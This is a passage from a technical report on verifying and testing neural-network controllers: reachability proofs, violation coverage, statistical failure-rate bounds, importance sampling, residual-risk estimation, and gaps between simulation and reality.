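If the analysis reaches the end, the part holds for every starting state in the set, including those that nobody simulated. If it stops early, the controller may still be safe, because the computed sets are deliberately too large and may contain unsafe states that the real system never reaches. The excess tends to grow at each step, because the bounds for one step become the starting set for the next. Splitting the starting states into smaller boxes and analysing each one separately gives tighter bounds but takes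 longer.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks containing 23 problems. The competition it reports is separate from the one for falsification tools. The table gives the results of the three tools that attempted the most problems.

| Tool | Problems attempted | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
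| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Some of the proofs are fast. In one benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds while the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that it does, each in under four seconds.

A safety proof holds only for the starting states included in the analysis. CORA's proof for a cart that balances a pole covers 40 percent of the permitted range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 percent of the full set by volume. JuliaReach could prove a quadrotor safe for only 1 percent of the range in each of six dimensions, or one part in a trillion by volume. CORA proved the quadrotor safe for the full set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes by splitting the set into 1,024 boxes.

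A proof also depends on the model of the loop. In another pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the system meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption.

Assumptions about people can change the result too. In an aircraft benchmark, the network advises a pilot, who can choose among several accelerations. From one initial climb rate, the tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst.

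No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The controller appears safe in simulation, but the computed sets grew too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. They also note that the networks have no more than a thousand neurons. JuliaReach ran faster than in 2025, but the results were otherwise essentially the same.

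These tools can also check one part of a specification at a time. In another benchmark, an airplane must keep its sideways position and three angles within limits. JuliaReach found a run that breaks the sideways limit within seven control steps. That run violates the joint specification, but it doesn't show whether the three angle limits can also be broken. A tester can verify each of those limits separately.

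A proof is plausible for the Synthify pendulum, which has only two state variables and a network within the size range of the benchmarks. However, the excess can grow over 200 control steps, compared with 20 for the competition's pendulum. The cart and pole, which most tools found too hard, has 500 steps.

Reachability analysis proves a part only up to the end of the time window. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use a method without a time limit. It requires an inductive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

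- It contains every starting state.
- From any state in it, one step of the closed loop leads to another state in it.
- Every state in it satisfies the requirement.

A system that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it can never violate the requirement. The second property is the hardest to check because it involves the network and the plant together. Zhou and Tripakis divide the set into regions and compute bounds on the network's actions in each one. They then check that the plant stays in the set under those actions, and split any region where the check fails. Each region needs its own bounds. If a car's steering were bounded only over the whole set, the check would have to allow for a hard left turn at the left edge of the road.

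This method took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking the network and plant together did not finish within an hour for any network with more than 56 neurons per layer. But someone has to propose the set first, and if it is not an invariant, the controller may still be safe.

Both methods need a mathematical model of the plant as well as the network. Testers usually have no such model for driving software in a traffic simulator, so they have to rely on activation checks, longer and different searches, and planted faults.

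### Why low coverage can be good news

Suppose a controller violates all four parts of its specification, and retraining stops it from violating three of them. The same search's coverage then falls from 100 percent to 25 percent because the controller is safer.

Coverage is therefore a way to compare testers on the same controller, with the same list of parts and the same budget. The parts that the controller can violate are then the same for every tester, even if nobody knows which they are. That set differs between controllers, and the strength of the search can differ too. Shi and colleagues tested two networks on each of three systems.

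| System | Network | PSY-TaLiRo coverage | Synthify coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Standard | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| CartPole | Larger | 12.5% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Standard | 0% | 25.0% |
| Pendulum | Larger | 0% | 100% |
| Self-driving | Standard | 50.0% | 100% |
| Self-driving | Larger | 50.0% | 100% |

PSY-TaLiRo's coverage was much lower on the larger CartPole network than on the standard one, but this doesn't show that the larger network is safer. Synthify found violations of all eight of the larger network's limits. PSY-TaLiRo's coverage was lower because its search worked less well on that network.

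It is more useful to report how many parts are violated, proved to hold and unresolved for each controller. For the standard pendulum network, the published results show one part violated, none proved and three unresolved. If someone proved the other three, coverage would still be 25 percent, but no tester could achieve more.

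## What coverage says about residual risk

A count of violated, proved and unresolved parts doesn't show how risky a controller is to use. Residual risk depends on how often the remaining violations will happen and how much harm they will do, and coverage measures neither. Coverage also leaves out every hazard that the specification doesn't mention. For example, if no requirement concerns cyclists, a collision with a cyclist may not change the coverage figure.

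Two self-driving cars can both have 100 percent coverage of the same four limits even if one breaks a limit on every tenth trip and the other does so once in a million trips, from starting states that took a search hours to find. Full coverage means only that each listed part of the specification can fail under the test conditions. Four runs are enough to violate four parts, and several faults may cause violations of the same part, so full coverage doesn't mean that the tests were thorough or that the controller is nearly repaired.

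If a team can put every kind of harm on one scale, the expected harm per run is:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a run violates part i, and sᵢ is the average harm from such a violation. For example, a car might leave its lane in 1 percent of runs, with a harm of 1, and hit someone in 0.01 percent, with a harm of 1,000. Lane departures then contribute 0.01 to the risk and collisions 0.1, ten times as much, although collisions are a hundred times rarer. Coverage counts each as one violated part.

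### What a thousand clean runs establish

The overall failure rate is a better guide to probability than coverage if the tester draws the runs independently from the operational distribution, which describes how often each starting state and disturbance occurs in real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n such runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no violations, setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is approximately 3/n.

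After 1,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would have no violations. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no side effects were observed.

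The bound on the whole specification's failure rate also applies to all of its parts at once, because a run that violates any part violates the whole. The same 1,000 runs therefore bound each part's failure rate at 0.3 percent, however many parts the specification has. Violation coverage after these runs is zero, but a reader could infer almost nothing from that figure alone.

The bound is per run, but some parts of the specification apply in only a few runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, and testers can do the same with subgroups of runs. If the car meets a red light in only 40 of the 1,000 runs, the bound on running a red light is 0.3 percent per run but about 7 percent per red light. The second figure matters if the car will be driven in a city with more traffic lights than the test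 roads.

Showing that a car fails on fewer than one trip in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At 87 seconds per run, the time a simulation took in the ROMAN experiments, one computer would need more than eight years to complete them.

### After the first failure

One failure in 1,000 runs raises the upper bound on the overall failure rate from 0.3 to 0.47 percent, and two raise it to 0.63 percent. The bound still applies to every part of the specification, but it becomes too loose for the parts that haven't failed. With 40 lane departures in 1,000 runs and no other violations, the bound is about 5 percent, far above any plausible rate of speeding or hard braking.

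The tester can then compute a bound for each part from its column of the grid. Because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a tester who reports several should correct for their number. A simple correction divides the 5 percent by the number of parts, m, so the bound for a part with no violations in n runs becomes ln(m/0.05)/n. For 1,000 runs, this is 0.44 percent with four parts and 0.64 percent with thirty. The correction loosens the bounds only a little, so a team with enough random runs has no reason to report only the overall rate.

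The overall violation rate also misleads when violating some parts of the specification is more serious than violating others. It makes a car that brakes too hard in 2 percent of runs look worse than one that hits a pedestrian in 1 percent. The rate can also stay the same while a repair changes the mix of violations, as with the retrained controller that stopped leaving its lane but began to follow too closely.

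Repairing a controller, especially by retraining it, produces a new controller, so earlier clean runs no longer support a bound on the failure rate. Repeating the test until it passes also weakens the evidence. If a controller's true failure rate is 0.3 percent, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of being clean. If a team makes ten repairs that leave that rate unchanged and runs a new batch after each, it has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one clean batch. The team should therefore report the failed batches as well as the clean one.

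### Why a search's runs don't count

The fraction of runs that fail during a search is often far higher than the controller's actual failure rate, because a good search concentrates its runs near violations. But a search that finds no violations can make a controller look safer than it is.

If simulated annealing makes ten attempts of 100 runs each and finds no violations, the 0.3 percent bound from 3/n with n = 1,000 may be far too low. Each attempt starts from a random state and changes it in small steps, so its 100 runs may all be similar. In the worst case, the 1,000 runs are little more informative than ten independent runs, for which the bound is 26 percent.

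The first run of each attempt can still give a bound if the tester draws these runs from the operational distribution and fixes the number of attempts beforehand. The first runs of 500 attempts are then 500 independent random runs, and if all of them are clean, the bound is 0.6 percent. Most search tools instead draw starting states evenly from the permitted range, which may differ greatly from real use.

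The simplest solution is to keep two sets of runs. The tester uses one to search for violations of every part of the specification, and a separate random set to measure how often the controller fails. The tester shouldn't move runs between the sets.

### Testing rare conditions more often

Random runs waste effort on easy conditions. Importance sampling lets the tester simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

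estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs x

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in real use, and q(x) is the probability that the tester drew it. Replacing "failed runs" with "runs that violated part i" gives an estimate for that part from the same runs.

Suppose it rains on 1 percent of real trips, but the tester simulates rain in half of 1,000 runs. The car fails in 20 of the 500 rainy runs and in none of the dry ones. Each rainy failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.04 percent. The raw share of failed runs is 2 percent, fifty times as high.

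A single dry failure would raise this estimate from 0.04 to 0.24 percent, because each dry run has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The tester has learned a lot about rain, but 500 dry runs without a failure only show that the failure rate in dry weather is probably below 0.6 percent.

The method also needs q to be positive wherever a failure could occur. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives an artificial example with two inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails when the first input is at least 3 or at most −3 and the second is at least 3. This happens about 3.6 times in a million draws, split equally between the two regions. If a tester draws inputs only around the region where the first input is at least 3, the estimate will be about 1.8 in a million, and the results will not show that half of the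 failures are missing. Violation coverage can help because a search aimed at every part of the specification may reveal a region that the sampler should include.

The ideal q would draw only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Nobody knows this distribution in advance, so adaptive methods approach it in stages. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the distribution of disturbances at each step depend on the system's current state. The algorithm fits q by minimising its forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from a relaxed version of the ideal distribution. This measure of the difference between two distributions is large when q gives little probability to likely failures. On four systems, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately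 than plain random sampling and existing forms of importance sampling.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a finite-sample guarantee, which bounds the estimate's error at a given confidence level. This makes the result more like the 3/n bound than an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, which is a single number that may be far too low if the sampler has missed a region.

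Reweighting usually can't turn runs from an ordinary falsification search into an estimate of residual risk. With simulated annealing, the probability of trying an input depends on all the earlier results, and most tools don't record that probability. A search that always moves downhill may have no chance of reaching some failures.

### Mapping the violating inputs

Part-X, one of the tools in the 2026 falsification competition, can draw on runs chosen by a search. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, developed it because other falsification tools offer no conclusion when a search ends without a violation. It divides the space into boxes and works as follows:

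1. Start with the whole input space as one box. Run tests in it and fit a Gaussian process that predicts robustness.
2. From the model, compute a cautiously low estimate of the box's minimum robustness and a cautiously high estimate of its maximum.
3. If the low estimate is above zero, label the box "satisfying". If the high estimate is below zero, label it "violating".
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen dimension and repeat the process in each half, unless the box has reached the minimum size.
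5. Continue to run some tests in the labelled boxes, mainly where the model predicts violations, and remove any label that the new results contradict.
6. When the budget runs out, use the models to estimate the share of the space that violates the specification.

Part-X relies on a model of robustness rather than on the frequency of failures, so the choice of runs doesn't bias its result in the usual way. It can divide the space using only runs from another tool. A box with too few runs stays unlabelled, which shows the tester which areas the other tool sampled too little.

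Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume that Part-X mislabels, under five assumptions:

- The input space is closed and bounded.
- Robustness is bounded.
- The space divides into regions within which robustness varies smoothly, though it may jump between them.
- The settings that control the Gaussian processes' variance and smoothness are known.
- The first runs in a box produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check of how well it predicts runs left out of the fitting.

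The fourth assumption doesn't hold exactly in practice, because Part-X estimates the variance from the data. The method also treats the system as deterministic, so it doesn't yet suit the flaky driving simulators.

The main test used the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. The three inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Violations were rarer when the aircraft started higher. Part-X used up to 5,000 simulations in each of 50 repetitions. Uniform random sampling used 250,000, apparently also in each repetition, since the published results don't fit a much smaller number.

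| Starting altitude (feet) | Repetitions with a violation, Part-X | Repetitions with a violation, random | Violating volume per million, Part-X | Violating volume per million, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 679 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2,300 feet, the two estimates almost agree, and Part-X's 95 percent interval (671 to 702 per million) is much narrower than random sampling's (550 to 808). At 2,338.2 feet, Pedrielli and colleagues found violations in almost four times as many repetitions with Part-X as with random sampling, but Part-X's volume estimate was about five times as large. Part-X seems to overestimate very small volumes, which is safer than underestimating them.

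At 2,350 feet, the result is inconclusive. No run came within 11 feet of the ground, but the interval for the violating volume goes from zero to 0.048 per million. The test engineer has to decide whether the upper limit is tolerable or whether to run more tests in the boxes most likely to contain a violation.

The violating volume equals the failure rate only if every input is equally likely in use. If pilots often enter the dangerous range of angles, a volume of five per million could mean a much higher failure rate. The experiment had only three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. A tester could run Part-X separately on each part of a specification to measure the violating volume for each, but this would multiply the number of simulations unless the parts shared runs.

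### Kinds of violation not yet seen

Random runs can also help estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of violation. The Good-Turing estimator, which biologists use for undiscovered species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all.

For example, suppose 1,000 random traffic scenes produce 20 of LawBreaker's violation patterns, four of them in only one scene each. The estimated chance that the next scene shows a new pattern is then 4/1,000. At that rate, the next 1,000 scenes would reveal about four new patterns, but the rate falls as fewer patterns remain to be found.

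If two of the four patterns occurred in the same scene, only three of the 1,000 scenes contain a pattern that no other scene has, so the chance that the next scene contains a new pattern is about 3/1,000. If the tester set aside each scene in turn and treated it as the next one, exactly three would contain a pattern that the other 999 lacked.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) applies this correction to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The paper defines residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far, which leaves out severity. Since nobody can count unseen bugs, Lee and Böhme count pieces of code that the tests have reached. A new bug would also be a discovery, so the probability of discovering anything new is an upper bound on the residual risk.

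*STADS* (2018), which introduced Böhme's approach to software testing, describes a fuzzing campaign with an estimated discovery probability of seven in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. A tester who accepts a probability of one in a million would continue after 12 hours and could stop after 24.

The correction matters because one input can reach a thousand new pieces of code at once. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth run raises the uncorrected estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The same run raises the corrected estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the corrected estimator's median error was about a fifth of the uncorrected estimator's. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The corrected estimate reached this threshold after 7.2 minutes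 and the uncorrected one after almost six hours.

In four programs with known bugs, even the corrected figure was tens to hundreds of times higher than the true probability of finding a bug, because most new code is harmless. Violation patterns largely avoid this problem, since each pattern is itself a failure. But the estimator counts only the kinds of violation that the checking program can recognise, so it can't account for hazards outside the specification. It also can't distinguish one undiscovered pattern with a probability of 0.3 percent from thirty with a probability of 0.01 percent each.

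All these estimates assume that every run comes independently from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to produce more inputs. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and reports that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk, so a tester may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level.

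Estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing are also inaccurate. When Lee and Böhme tested two of them on the same eight programs, one underestimated the discovery probability by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and the other overestimated it by almost two. Lee and Böhme's correction reduced the overestimate, but only to about one and a half orders of magnitude.

Adaptive bias can be just as serious in closed-loop tests. On CartPole, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only half of the limits. If it found each of these at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, because no kind of violation appeared exactly once. Yet Synthify found violations of the other limits too. A search that stops checking a part of the specification after its first violation would make the estimate too high, because every kind of violation it found would appear exactly once.

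### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, and researchers have often checked whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes an early study by Wong and colleagues in which fault detection correlated more strongly with coverage than with the number of tests. In another early study, a team examined an industrial program with known faults and concluded that coverage was a sensible measure of test effectiveness.

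The best-known evidence against coverage comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured 31,000 sets of tests for five Java systems. According to *Silent Success* (2026), the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate once they controlled for the number of tests. A larger set usually has more coverage and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself contributes little.

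Later results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation on one large system and a strong one on another. It also cites an analysis of whole projects in which coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release. Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection improved substantially only once coverage was high.

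Two 2026 studies of tests written by large language models suggest why the results differ. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, coverage correlated at only about 0.1 with the mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests detect. Almost all the tests had coverage close to 100 percent, so coverage varied too little to predict much. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* used real bugs and found correlations below 0.5 across all the sets of tests, but moderate to strong correlations when it averaged the results for each language model. Coverage may therefore be better for comparing tools than for judging one set of tests.

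Tests with high coverage can also miss particular types of fault. *Testability First!* (2019) cites work by Schwartz and colleagues in which tests with high code coverage found some types of fault less often than others. It also cites a survey in which programmers said that designing tests for different requirements is often better than maximising code coverage. The survey reports professional opinion, not measurements, but it supports splitting a safety specification into parts.

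For neural networks, the closest evidence to closed-loop control comes from a small experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which compared neuron coverage with the rewards of two networks that had learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill. High neuron coverage did not go with high reward, but reward measures how well a controller performs, not how many faults a set of tests finds. Neuron criteria, however, helped FalsifAI find violations more often. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a review of 89 papers, still lists the relationship between such coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

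Violation coverage counts the parts of the specification that tests have violated, so unlike code coverage or neuron coverage, it increases only when a test finds a failure. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) found that coverage predicts fault detection much better when it counts only code whose results the tests check. Violation coverage always includes such a check, which gives some reason to expect it to predict fault detection well but isn't direct evidence that it does.

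The experiments with Synthify, MORLOT and LawBreaker use coverage or the number of violated requirements as the final score, so they don't show whether a higher score predicts anything else, such as how many underlying faults the tests find or how often the controller fails in use after repair. A direct test would plant known faults in many controllers, run equal-sized test sets on each, and compare each set's coverage with the number of planted faults it exposed.

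### From the simulator to the road

Bounds from simulated runs apply only to the simulator. A million runs without a failure on a simulated dry road lower the bound on the failure rate for that road, but they don't show how the car would behave on real ice.

*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) describes three ways a simulator can depart from reality. The simulator's equations may simplify the physics, its sensors may be more or less accurate than real ones, and it may leave out conditions such as weather. Any of these can add violations that wouldn't happen in reality or hide ones that would.

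Small differences between simulators can affect how many violations a search finds. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), by the same researchers, combined an accurate simulator with a less accurate one to save time. The less accurate version either added noise to the accurate simulator's states or rounded them to two decimal places. On a cart that balances a pole, the search found more violations with the rounded version than with the noisy one. Both versions were artificial, so this result doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

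The assumed operational distribution can be wrong too. Suppose a car fails on 1 percent of trips in rain and 0.05 percent in dry weather. If rain makes up 2 percent of the test runs, the overall failure rate is 0.07 percent. If it rains on 20 percent of real trips, the rate in use is 0.24 percent, more than three times as high, even if the simulator is perfect. Keeping separate results for rain and dry weather lets the team recalculate the rate when it learns more about real conditions.

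Only physical runs can bound the real failure rate without assumptions about the simulator. After 300 clean physical runs drawn from the operational distribution, the upper bound is 1 percent. If the simulator also gave the correct result for all 300, it is probably wrong in at most 1 percent of cases. But even a million clean simulated runs would not improve the bound, because the real system could still fail in all of that 1 percent.

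To get more from the simulations, the tester has to assume something about how they relate to reality. Shahrooei and colleagues assume that robustness in the accurate simulator is a multiple of robustness in the faster, less accurate one plus an error, which they estimate from runs on both. They cite earlier work that combined simulations with physical experiments to tune a controller, so a similar approach may be possible for safety tests. A team can also use simulated violations to choose which physical tests to try first, but tests chosen this way can't count towards the 300 random ones.
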